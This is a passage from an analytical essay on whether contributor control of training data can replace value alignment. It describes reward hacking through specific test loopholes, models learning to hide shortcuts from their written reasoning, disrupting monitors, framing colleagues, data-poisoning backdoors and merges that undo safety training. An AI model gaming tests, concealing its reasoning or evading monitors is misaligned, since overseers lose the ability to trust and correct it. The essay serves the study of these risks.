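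The hospitals could avoid the problem by agreeing on fixed fees. ABC could also pay owners each time an answer uses their material, which is easier to measure than the material's influence on a model's parameters. But an owner could then hire people to ask questions that its documents answer, as some websites pay for fake clicks on the ads they display. Audits would catch the more obvious cases.

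Data poisoning gives a contributor a more dangerous kind of influence, because it bypasses votes and scores. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and needed roughly the same number of documents at every model and dataset size. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for later training.

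This is a problem for any scheme that tries to keep each contributor's influence in proportion to its data. A contributor with a thousandth of the documents, and a thousandth of the votes, could still plant a behaviour that nobody voted for. Adding more honest contributors wouldn't dilute the effect. Souly and colleagues tested models that are small by current standards, but the trend in their results gives no reason to expect that size alone will protect larger ones.

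Contributor control did not create this problem, since anyone can already publish malicious pages for a crawler to collect. It could even help, because the developer would know who its contributors were, could hold them to a contract, and could delete a bad contributor's module. But if a hospital joins because its records stay private, others can't inspect those records. They could test the hospital's module before adding it to the assistant, but a backdoor stays hidden until somebody happens to use the trigger. Li and colleagues traced a backdoor to the training examples that planted it, but they had all the training data and knew what behaviour to look for.

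### The people who maintain the system

Some parts of a modular assistant belong to no contributor, and whoever maintains them has power over everyone. In FlexOlmo, for instance, the builder of the frozen public model sets the shared layers.

Control of the router matters just as much. In the earlier example, scores of 2 for the hospital's module and 1 for the publisher's gave the hospital about 73% of the weight. If the router's maintainer raised the publisher's score to 4, the hospital's weight would drop to about 12%. The hospital's data, permissions and votes would not change, so it might never find out why the assistant had stopped mentioning its protocols.

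In a system that looks things up, whoever orders the directory of sources has similar power, because people tend to rely on the sources at the top of a list. OpenMined currently develops both the protocol and the directory for its version of ABC. It is a non-profit with a declared interest in spreading control, which counts in its favour, but its staff, funders and aims could change.

Trask and Strahm want a government programme modelled on ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew. The comparison is encouraging, because no company owns the internet's basic standards and anyone can build on them. But Tori Noble, writing on Techdirt in June 2026, objects that some companies are trying to embed their business models in the standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules. Noble worries that publishers and technology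 companies will close off the open web. Some supporters of contributor control might like that result, but they would be less pleased if the next change to the standards favoured developers.

Somebody also needs emergency powers. If one of the assistant's sources starts giving lethal doses, the contributors can't wait a month for a vote. Madhwal and colleagues treat emergency authority and dependence on outside services as separate layers of control in DAOs, so a measure of how widely votes are spread can miss both. Someone who can suspend a dangerous source overnight can also use that power against a rival's source. A sensible rule would end every suspension after two weeks unless the contributors confirmed it.

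Contributors can also protect themselves by reading the code, if it is public, and using attestation to check that the server runs it. Or they could copy the code and start again elsewhere. This threat restrains whoever maintains the software, but only partly, because the users and the other contributors would have to move too.

### Compared with a single developer

Contributor control should be compared with the control a company already has over a model it trains itself. Several of these problems look smaller in that comparison. Shoptet decides for its own shops and Reddit for its own posts, but neither decides how a model behaves. Even a scheme dominated by a few large publishers might be accountable to more people than one company's management is.

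How much safety distributing control provides depends on how many parts of the scheme someone must capture to control the whole. Suppose there are five parts, each with an independent 10% chance of capture. The chance that at least one is captured is about 41%, and the chance that three or more are is under 1%. A scheme in which any one part gives control of the whole is therefore about four times as likely to be captured as a single developer with the same 10% risk, while a scheme that requires three parts is less than a tenth as likely. Capturing defaults or platforms mostly gives control over one slice of the data, but capturing the shared layers or the training software comes much closer to giving control of the whole assistant.

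A single developer is also easier to hold responsible. When Meta announced its new terms, it was clear whom to sue. If a drug firm steered the medical assistant through 501 invented patients, the firm's preferences would look like the forum's. Public voting records would help, as they do in DAOs, where researchers can count each delegate's votes. But patients may not want their votes on medical questions to be public.

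The greatest difference is what the captor gets. If contributor control replaced value alignment, the assistant's only training in honesty or caution would be whatever its contributors' choices happened to produce. The drug firm would then only have to capture those choices to make the assistant recommend its painkiller to people with failing kidneys. If someone had also trained the assistant to be honest about side effects, the firm would have to overcome that training too. Such training offers little protection against a corrupt developer, who can retrain the model. Contributor control is the better safeguard in that case because the contributors can refuse to supply the data.

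## Safety guarantees for people outside the agreement

Even a scheme that nobody has captured can hurt people who take no part in it. Suppose every contributor to the medical assistant has its proper share of control, and all users get the sources they ask for. A man asks how to sedate his elderly mother without her noticing. The fifth premise of the substitution claim is that the scheme still protects people like her.

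### When the user and the sources agree

Under ABC, a prediction goes ahead if the user picks the sources and the sources agree to support it. Let *u* be what the answer is worth to the user, *s* what it is worth to the source, and *t* what it is worth to a third party. The answer goes ahead if

u > 0 and s > 0

But if the aim is to do more good than harm overall, it should go ahead only if

u + s + t > 0

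Suppose the answer is worth 10 to the son, the owner of a pharmacology database earns a fee worth 2 for supplying it, and the mother loses 500. Both parties to the deal gain, so they agree to it, but the net result is a loss of 488. Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction an externality. Getting consent from more data owners doesn't help, because none of them bears the mother's loss.

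In theory, outsiders can sometimes solve this by bargaining. The neighbours could pay the factory to fit a filter, or the factory could pay them to put up with the smoke. The mother can't bargain, because the son's plan depends on her not knowing about it, and nobody should have to pay to avoid being drugged.

OpenMined considers harmful uses from the data owner's side. One complaint in *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* is that owners today can't withdraw their support when their data contribute to harm. ABC would let them, which is an improvement, but it helps the mother only if the database's owner finds out what the son intends and cares enough to refuse. The permission rule doesn't require anyone to consider her interests. The continuous public consent that OpenMined promises comes from contributors and users.

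The owner may also have good reasons to answer such questions. Nurses sometimes have to hide medicine in the food of patients with dementia who refuse tablets, and need to know how to do it safely. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a system that judges only the content of a request will refuse some legitimate users and help some dangerous ones. He proposes that software sort a model's outputs into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and release each category only to users with the right verified credentials.

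The database could adopt this idea and answer only registered nurses, which would keep out most sons. But a credential doesn't show what its holder intends, and this son might be a nurse. Somebody also has to define the categories and decide which credentials give access to them. If each owner sets its own rules, a malicious user can look for the owner with the loosest ones.

### Harmless answers that are dangerous together

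Combining answers from several sources can endanger someone even when no source has been careless. Suppose a man is looking for his former wife, who moved away to escape him, and he knows she has a rare kidney disorder. Her sister has written on a patient forum that she now gets her treatment in Leeds. The forum lets people search its posts about hospitals because patients find them useful. The hospital in Leeds tells anyone who asks that its clinic for the disorder meets on the first Tuesday of the month, because it wants patients to come on the right day. With both answers, the man knows where and when to wait for her.

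*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that this can happen. It models agents with sets of capabilities and rules by which some capabilities together produce another. The smallest case has three capabilities and one rule, that A and B together produce C. Here A is knowing her city, B is knowing the clinic's day, and C is knowing where to find her. The forum supplies only A and the hospital only B, so a test of either one would correctly show that it can't reach C. A map of which single capability leads to which other wouldn't show the danger either, because neither A nor B leads to C by itself.

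The proof uses a counterexample that the paper describes as "intentionally minimal". The proof shows that checking components one at a time can't guarantee the safety of the whole, however well designed they are. It doesn't show how often harmless components make a dangerous whole, and combining most pairs of facts adds no danger.

If the man asked where to find his former wife, both servers would see the question and could refuse. He can avoid a refusal by asking two innocent questions instead. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows more generally that for any program, there are two others that do its job when run one after the other, though neither does it alone. A monitor that read everything each agent sees could spot the pieces, but the paper notes that in practice the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety mechanisms.

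Under contributor control, different parties normally hold the two halves of the man's conversation. The forum and the hospital set their own policies and run their own servers, and the techniques that keep their data private also keep each from seeing what the other has released. A single developer has a limited advantage because it holds both halves and can look for the pattern, but the man could put his second question to another company's model.

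### What many refusals add

Defenders of contributor control can reply that fifty data owners provide fifty barriers where a developer provides only one. A company that wants to keep a customer, or that misjudges a request, can release everything its model has learned, whereas under ABC each owner can still refuse.

How much this helps depends on whether the user needs all the owners or only one. Suppose each owner wrongly agrees to a dangerous request 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the user needs data from *k* owners, then

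probability that he gets them all = 0.1^k

With three owners this is 0.1%, which is a hundred times safer than one developer who makes the same mistake 10% of the time. But if any one of *k* owners can supply what he needs, then

probability that at least one agrees = 1 − 0.9^k

With twenty owners this is about 88%. Adding owners makes the scheme safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second.

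So the reply works when the necessary data are scarce and their holders are careful. Some biological data may meet both conditions. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a guest on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Bioinfohazards*, co-wrote a paper calling for access controls on functional biological data that could teach AI models extremely dangerous capabilities. If only a few laboratories hold such data, each can check who is asking for them and why. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments suggest that a model can't easily make up for missing technical knowledge of this kind.

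The reply fails for knowledge that many people hold. Hundreds of textbooks and websites describe common sedatives, and the son needs only one of them. He may not need any if the model learned enough pharmacology in pretraining. Owners' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. If most owners use the same default policy, or the same software to recognise dangerous requests, they will probably all miss the same dangerous questions.

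Even in biology, one laboratory can undo the others' work by sharing its data, either because it needs money or because it doesn't understand what a model could learn from the data. A common access system with binding rules would prevent this, but individual laboratories would no longer decide who can use their data.

### What a guarantee would cover

A safety guarantee is a supported assurance that a system will not do a stated harmful thing under stated conditions. For example, someone might guarantee that version 4 of the medical assistant, running with the hospital's and the publisher's modules, will not explain how to secretly sedate a person. Ten thousand failed attempts to get such an explanation might support this guarantee. The guarantee does not cover version 5, or version 4 with the forum's module added.

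That is awkward for a system built to let people add and remove modules. Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo to allow this without retraining, which removes the pause in which a developer would normally test a new version.

If each of *n* modules can be on or off, there are 2ⁿ configurations. Seven modules give 128, including the public model on its own, and a team could test them all. Fifty modules give about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, which would take roughly 36 million years to test at one per second. These counts leave out updates to the modules and changes to how much weight each one gets.

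An inspector can't always avoid this by approving modules individually and treating a configuration as safe exactly when all its modules are approved. *Pandora's Toolbox* includes a short proof, which the search for the former wife illustrates. The forum's posts are safe alongside another hospital's timetable, so the inspector must approve both. The Leeds timetable is safe alongside a collection of recipes, so the inspector must approve those too. The forum's posts and the Leeds timetable are then both approved, but they are unsafe together. The inspector could refuse to approve the forum, but that would also block every harmless use of its posts.

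Testing small groups is more promising. Fifty modules form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, which software could work through. But testing only pairs could miss some failures. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) examines updates to a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It reports tests of all eight combinations of three updates, from none to all three. In some sets, only the three updates together caused a violation, and the other seven combinations were safe and still useful. These were software updates, not modules trained on different owners' data, so the rate of such failures for an assistant like FlexOlmo could be higher or lower. Still, if some failures need three parts, there is no obvious reason why others couldn't need four or five.

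The inspector could also test configurations at random. If 3,000 of them all pass, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the rest would fail. With 1.1 × 10¹⁵ configurations, that could still leave more than a trillion that fail. Most users would never come across one of these, since they would probably choose from a few popular configurations. But a malicious user can try unusual combinations until one of them answers his request.

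### When models merge

Modules can also change one another's behaviour, especially when a developer merges their weights. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) cites a 2024 paper on merging and safety by Hammoud and colleagues, subtitled "One bad model spoils the bunch". *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that even models that each refuse harmful requests can produce a merged model that answers them.

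Part of the explanation is that merging treats safety training as a quantity to add or subtract. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the difference that safety training makes to a model's weights as a vector:

τ = weights after safety training − weights before

Adding τ to a related model can make it safer, and subtracting it can undo the training. When a developer averages several models, other changes to the weights can interfere with τ or dilute it. The survey mentions SafeMERGE, a method that merges only selected layers to preserve safety training. For medical models, it lists transferring clinical expertise without weakening the safeguards as an open problem.

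The survey also describes Personalized Soups, a method that lets individual users adjust a merged model to their own values. This would suit a user who wants blunter answers about her own kidneys, but not the mother, because her son would be the one adjusting the values.

A merged model isn't always more dangerous than the models people can already get. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports on merging each of two post-trained models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its own base model. As the base model's share rose, scores on a test of toxic text got worse and settled near the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. The paper calls the base model a "Safety Floor" and argues that a mixture no worse than the base model adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model.

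That is reasonable for a model mixed with its own public base. It is less reassuring for contributor control, because a module trained on a hospital's private records has no public version to compare it with. The guaranteed minimum is also low, since a base model hasn't been trained when to refuse. These results matter most for systems like BAR, which averages shared layers from several modules. FlexOlmo avoids this problem by keeping its modules' weights separate, but its modules can still be dangerous in combination.

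### Who can switch it off

If no test can rule out every dangerous configuration, being able to stop the system when one turns up matters a great deal. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) considers an extreme case, a plan in which thousands of participants train a model together over the internet and earn a share of it in proportion to the computing power they contribute. The network stores pieces of the model on many machines, and no participant or group can extract a working copy for less than it would cost to train the model from scratch.

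A few people can shut down an ordinary model by cutting the power to its servers. Long's model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it. He writes that all participants would have to withdraw within a short time to stop it. This slightly overstates the problem, because the model stops once the remaining machines can't support it. But if a model needs 100 machines and the network has 1,000, then 901 have to leave without being replaced.

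The more capable the model, the more its owners earn, so participants would give up income by leaving and outsiders would have a reason to join. Bitcoin shows how well such incentives can work. By Long's estimate, its network drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what the 350,000 AI chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use. If participants only spot-check each other's work, outsiders might be able to stop a dangerous training run by spending heavily to disrupt it. If the checks require few resources and are nearly perfect, Long thinks outsiders may only be able to stop the run by physical means, such as cutting communication lines.

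Long calls this the most significant long-term risk of his plan, but argues that the plan would reduce risk overall. Everyone would know what data went into the model, so hidden flaws would be easier to find. Nobody could take the weights away and remove the safeguards, since any change would need many participants to agree. Companies would also have less reason to race each other if the largest models required cooperation. These are serious advantages, though Long works for Pluralis Research, which is developing this approach. Requiring many participants to agree would also slow down urgent repairs as well as harmful changes. When Long wrote, nobody had built a system with all the properties his plan needs at the scale of the largest models.

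Contributor control removes the ability to shut a model off only if the contributors distribute the running of the model as well as the data. In the medical assistant, the hospital can shut off its own module immediately, which it couldn't do with an ordinary model that had learned from its records. Whoever runs the shared layers can shut off the rest.

Contributors could also share control over whether the system runs. With the simplest form of secret sharing, the system works only if every party takes part, so any one of fifty contributors could stop it. This would improve safety in an emergency, but if each contributor's server failed independently 1% of the time, the system would be unavailable about 39% of the time. Any contributor could also threaten to stop it during a dispute over fees. As a compromise, the system could run with any thirty of the fifty. Stopping it would then take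 twenty-one contributors, who would have to agree quickly that there was an emergency.

### Who answers for the harm

American states have begun to impose safety duties on AI developers, and these laws assume that the developer can be identified. This is how the three main laws stand in early December 2026.

| Law | Status | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days |
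| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | 72 hours |

All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report their risk assessments when they release a model. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, also requires large developers to name their main owners and three points of contact before they may operate a model in the state.

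Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit covers the developer's compliance with the law, which doesn't establish that its model is safe. These duties may not last in their present form. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws.

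The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws, as rules that generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risks. For general-purpose models, the Act's duties fall on the "provider", whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

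These definitions don't fit a model with many makers well. Suppose fifty hospitals each use 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train a module on top of a small public model. Together they use 2 × 10²⁶, twice the threshold. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On a plain reading, none of the fifty qualifies, though SB 53 itself doesn't define "person". New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the fifty might count as one developer there. A court would have to decide whether hospitals that trained their modules separately, and may never have dealt with each other, were acting in concert.

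Most modular models will be too small to reach the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so FlexOlmo's public model needed about 4 × 10²² operations, less than 1/2,000 of the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed it today, though analysts expect more than 200 to do so by 2030.

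These laws would do little for the mother in any case. They concern catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The New York and Illinois laws create no right for injured people to sue, and in California the Attorney General enforces the penalties. She could still sue under ordinary law, which the New York act expressly leaves in place. But she would have to decide whether to blame the database, the builder of the public model, the maintainer of the router or only her son. Because the system is modular, any defendant could plausibly blame the others, and the New York act preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

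### Limits, certificates and an operator

One remedy is to set limits that no contributor or user can waive. For example, the assistant would refuse to help secretly drug someone, even if the user and every contributor had agreed to it. Such limits would apply directly to what the assistant does, whereas a permanent core of safety data controls what the model learns.

A developer could train safety limits into the shared layers, but that would be value alignment. Alternatively, the operator could filter the final answer, which combines what the sources produced. A defender of the substitution claim could accept a filter as a mere constraint, since it does not change the model's values. But someone must still decide what the filter blocks and build software that recognises those things in cases nobody foresaw. This raises most of the questions that contributor control was supposed to avoid,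 including how to determine whether a request comes from a nurse or a poisoner.

The filter would also have to link questions across sources and over time to catch the man who splits his question in two. That requires a central record of what people ask a medical assistant, which many patients would find alarming. A secure enclave could hold the record, and attestation could prove to contributors that only an agreed program reads it. But whoever chose the program would still decide which patterns counted as suspicious.

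Certified configurations would make testing manageable. Instead of 10¹⁵ combinations, the scheme could allow twenty, each tested as a whole by an independent laboratory. But if a configuration has twelve modules and one owner withdraws, the remaining eleven form a configuration that nobody has tested. The laboratory could prepare by also testing each configuration with any one module missing, which means 13 tests per configuration, or 260 in all. Allowing for up to two missing modules raises that to 79 per configuration, or 1,580 in all. This is feasible if software can run most of the tests.

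Under certification, users could no longer choose sources freely, and a new contributor would have to wait until the laboratory added it to a certified set. The laboratory would therefore decide which owners' data could reach users and in what combinations. A certified configuration might still fail on a question that nobody thought to test, so the laboratory would need the power to withdraw a certificate at short notice.

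The third remedy is an accountable operator, a single organisation that runs the assistant and is responsible for the harm the assistant does. This deals with the externality directly. In the earlier example, the database earned 2 for an answer that cost the mother 500. If the operator receives that fee and has to compensate her, answering becomes unprofitable once more than one in 250 of these harms leads to a successful claim. The operator would have its own reason to check who is asking about sedatives. The operator would also need insurance, because a small one could go bankrupt before paying.

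Making an operator liable for the whole assistant is fairer than making every contributor liable, provided that the operator has the power to inspect modules, reject combinations, keep records and switch the assistant off without waiting for a vote. Making every contributor liable would probably drive away the careful hospitals first, since they have the most to lose and can't control what the others supply.

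The company that trained the public model doesn't have to hold any of these powers. A legislature could set the limits, an independent laboratory could certify the configurations, and the contributors could elect the board of a cooperative that runs the service. The contributors would keep control over fees, access to their records and most of what the assistant tells people about painkillers, but even a unanimous vote could not allow the assistant to help the son.

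## Whether contributors' choices determine the goals a model learns

Limits like these restrain the medical assistant whatever its goals are. The sixth premise of the substitution claim is that contributors' choices about data determine which goals the model learns. A model has a goal, in the sense used here, if it acts to bring about some outcome in many different situations, including ones its training didn't cover. It doesn't have to want anything in the way a person does. If the premise is false, the hospital, the publisher and the forum could control their data perfectly and still get an assistant that pursues a goal none of them chose.

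The argument for the premise is that a network starts with random parameters, which contain no goals, so the finished model must have got its goals from training. Since training uses data, whoever chooses the data determines the goals. This is close to Andrew Trask's remark about who decides how a model behaves.

Much of this argument is right. Data do strongly affect a model's conduct, as Tice and colleagues showed by adding stories of well-behaved AI systems to a small model's pretraining data. But the argument equates training with data, when the developer also chooses what to reward, how long to train and how fast the parameters change. It also depends on contributors being able to tell what their data will teach. A contributor who can't predict a document's effect can decide whether to include it, but can't control what the model learns from it.

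### Narrow data with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards because they gave interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. A model trained on secure code showed no such change.

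*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* extended the experiment from code to advice. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4o write thousands of questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, and training on correct answers didn't. When a user asked a model trained only on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

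The subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than the obviously wrong ones. With subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the examples were wrong, though with insecure code it took three quarters.

Suppose the publisher's back catalogue contains a few thousand pages of outdated advice on doses. A pharmacist with enough time could find the errors, and removing them would be worthwhile. But because the pages contain nothing about robbing banks, a careful reader would expect an assistant trained on them to get doses wrong, not to recommend crime.

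Checking data for errors may not be enough to prevent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) paired chemistry questions posted online with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer. Training on either set caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. A chemist who inspected the upvoted set would probably have approved it. Part of the effect may occur because almost any further training can erode a model's earlier safety training. Whatever the cause, the contributor couldn't have foreseen the misalignment.

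*Persona Features* offers an explanation. A model learns to imitate the many characters in its pretraining text, including villains. Training it on bad advice pushes it towards the sort of character who gives bad advice, and that character does other bad things too. The researchers found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. If this explanation is right, the effect of one contributor's data depends on what everybody else supplied. The publisher's old pages would have made the model act like villains that novelists wrote, although neither the publisher nor the novelists chose that result.

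Other contributors' data can also prevent the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models trained on ordinary chats mixed with risky financial advice, encouragement of extreme sports or bad medical advice. Only one became clearly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time, and the paper attributes the other models' results to the chats. Misalignment is also fairly easy to repair. In OpenAI's experiment, about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. A careful hospital could therefore help a lot with a small contribution, provided somebody had noticed the problem.

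Emergent misalignment is also less common than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models it appeared consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It tends to appear late in training. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, stopping after 8 of about 40 steps kept 93% of the coding skill without significant misalignment. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all the skill.

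This is encouraging for safety but does not support the sixth premise. In the GPT-4o comparison, the model behaved very differently at the two learning rates even though the examples were the same. The developer chooses the learning rate and when to stop training, and needs to test the model's behavior to make either choice well.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A contributor can usually find something wrong in data that causes emergent misalignment, but there may be nothing to find in data that causes subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and train a "student", a second copy of the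 same base model, on the rest. The student often starts naming the owl as its favourite animal, and may bring up owls when asked for a short story.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less computing power, freezes the parameters and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while the smallest adapter, of rank 1, has 8,000. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher instructed to love cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with a rank-1 adapter.

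Researchers disagree about what this means. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and vanished with full fine-tuning, and concluded that it is a fragile by-product of adapters. Small adapters need a higher learning rate, so Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each size and found that the effect weakens as adapters grow. They also strengthened the effect in large adapters by penalising big changes to the parameters, a standard precaution against unwanted side effects. Full fine-tuning also passes on the trait, but needs far more data. Feng and colleagues' explanation seems better supported, and it suggests that the effect could matter in large training runs. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that traits pass between models that handle images, and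 that the effect grows with the amount of data from the teacher.

The risk lies in text that AI models write, since the transfer is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. There is no evidence here that a nurse's handwritten notes carry hidden preferences into a model. But a hospital with a million records might well have a model summarise them before contributing them. If that model has a slight preference for one brand of painkiller, the summaries could pass it on, even if the hospital deletes every mention of the brand.

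Inspecting the data would sometimes reveal this. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests instead of continuing lists of numbers. The researchers filter out answers that refer to the preference, but students still acquire it, including students built on other base models. Feng and colleagues note that people and AI judges can often spot subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers. Lists of numbers give a reader much less evidence.

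A third method, logit-linear selection, needs no new text at all. It starts from an existing collection of rated answers, in which each question has a preferred response and a rejected one. Someone writes an instruction that describes the trait they want, such as "flatter the user", and uses a model to give each pair a score:

score = [log P(preferred, with the instruction) − log P(rejected, with the instruction)] − [log P(preferred) − log P(rejected)]

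P is the probability that the model writes that response. If the preferred response is normally twice as likely as the rejected one, but six times as likely with the instruction, the score is log 6 − log 2, or about 1.1. Training another model on the highest-scoring pairs, without the instruction, gives it the trait.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports choosing 25,000 pairs from about 740,000 in this way to pass on either sycophancy or misalignment, which had more effect than a random selection from the same collection. Very small selections may be enough for some traits. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) presents 6,575 datasets that affect models in unexpected ways, and one of its methods keeps 150 of 50,000 rows.

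This is a serious problem for the sixth premise, because every contributor could have been honest and approved every item. The hospital controls whether its ratings are available, but whoever picks 25,000 pairs out of 740,000 has a great deal of control over what a model learns from those ratings. Withdrawals also change the selection, though ordinary ones would be unlikely to favor a particular trait by accident. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* presents a tool that can recover a description of the hidden trait from the chosen data. The tool could be used by an auditor who saw the whole selection, but not by a hospital that saw only its own ratings.

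### Training without an outside contributor

Contributors can't inspect or withhold training data that the model generates itself. In reinforcement learning, a hospital's old cases may supply the questions, but the model learns from its own attempts to answer them, which a program scores. If the model tries each of 1,000 cases 50 times, it produces 50,000 attempts that the hospital didn't write.

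A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score through a loophole in the scoring program without doing the task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack on the company's own coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and published their code.

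Researchers gave models hard programming problems and rewarded solutions that passed a set of tests, but left three loopholes. A solution could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison passed. It could also quit before the tests ran, with the signal that normally means success, or rewrite the test report to read "passed". Some models learned about the loopholes from a prompt that also told them not to use the loopholes. Others learned about them from about 70,000 synthetic news articles, research papers and blog posts.

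Every model that got the prompt learned to cheat under most settings, despite the instruction. Of the models that learned from documents, the two Olmo models cheated and the two GPT-OSS models didn't. The researchers then ran six tests of misconduct on the Olmo models. The rates of misaligned behaviour on three of those tests are below.

| Model and run | Betley and colleagues' questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
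|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

Cheating on code can come with serious misconduct elsewhere, but the misconduct is patchy and varies between runs of the same model. Some of it has other causes. The smaller Olmo model became slightly more misaligned even when the researchers closed the loopholes, and for two of the four models, the synthetic documents increased misconduct before any reinforcement learning. *Persona Features* reports a milder version of the same pattern. A model that learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

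The training signal that makes a model misaligned can be very small. In another of OpenAI's experiments, a grader gave a reasoning model higher scores for wrong advice. The model became misaligned, although it received only these scores and saw no examples of bad conduct written by someone else.

A mistake in the scoring can also change what a model discloses. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words about hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the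 penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The run with the mistake was small and didn't feed into any product. But even if contributors had approved every document used to train the model, the scoring mistake would have taught it to hide its shortcuts.

Defenders of contributor control could also ask that contributors write the scoring programs. Having the hospital write the program that judges diagnoses would probably improve it, because doctors can recognize a lucky guess. But Google made its mistake unintentionally, and the hospital's program would have mistakes too. Reinforcement learning can also change parts of the model that no contributor owns, as it did in BAR after the team unfroze the shared layers.

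### One set of data, several goals

Even with perfect data and perfect scoring, the same training can fit several goals. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, and during training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran straight past it to the end of the level. The agent still dodged enemies well, but it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

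Nobody had made a mistake in the scoring. Getting the coin and going right call for the same actions in every training level, so

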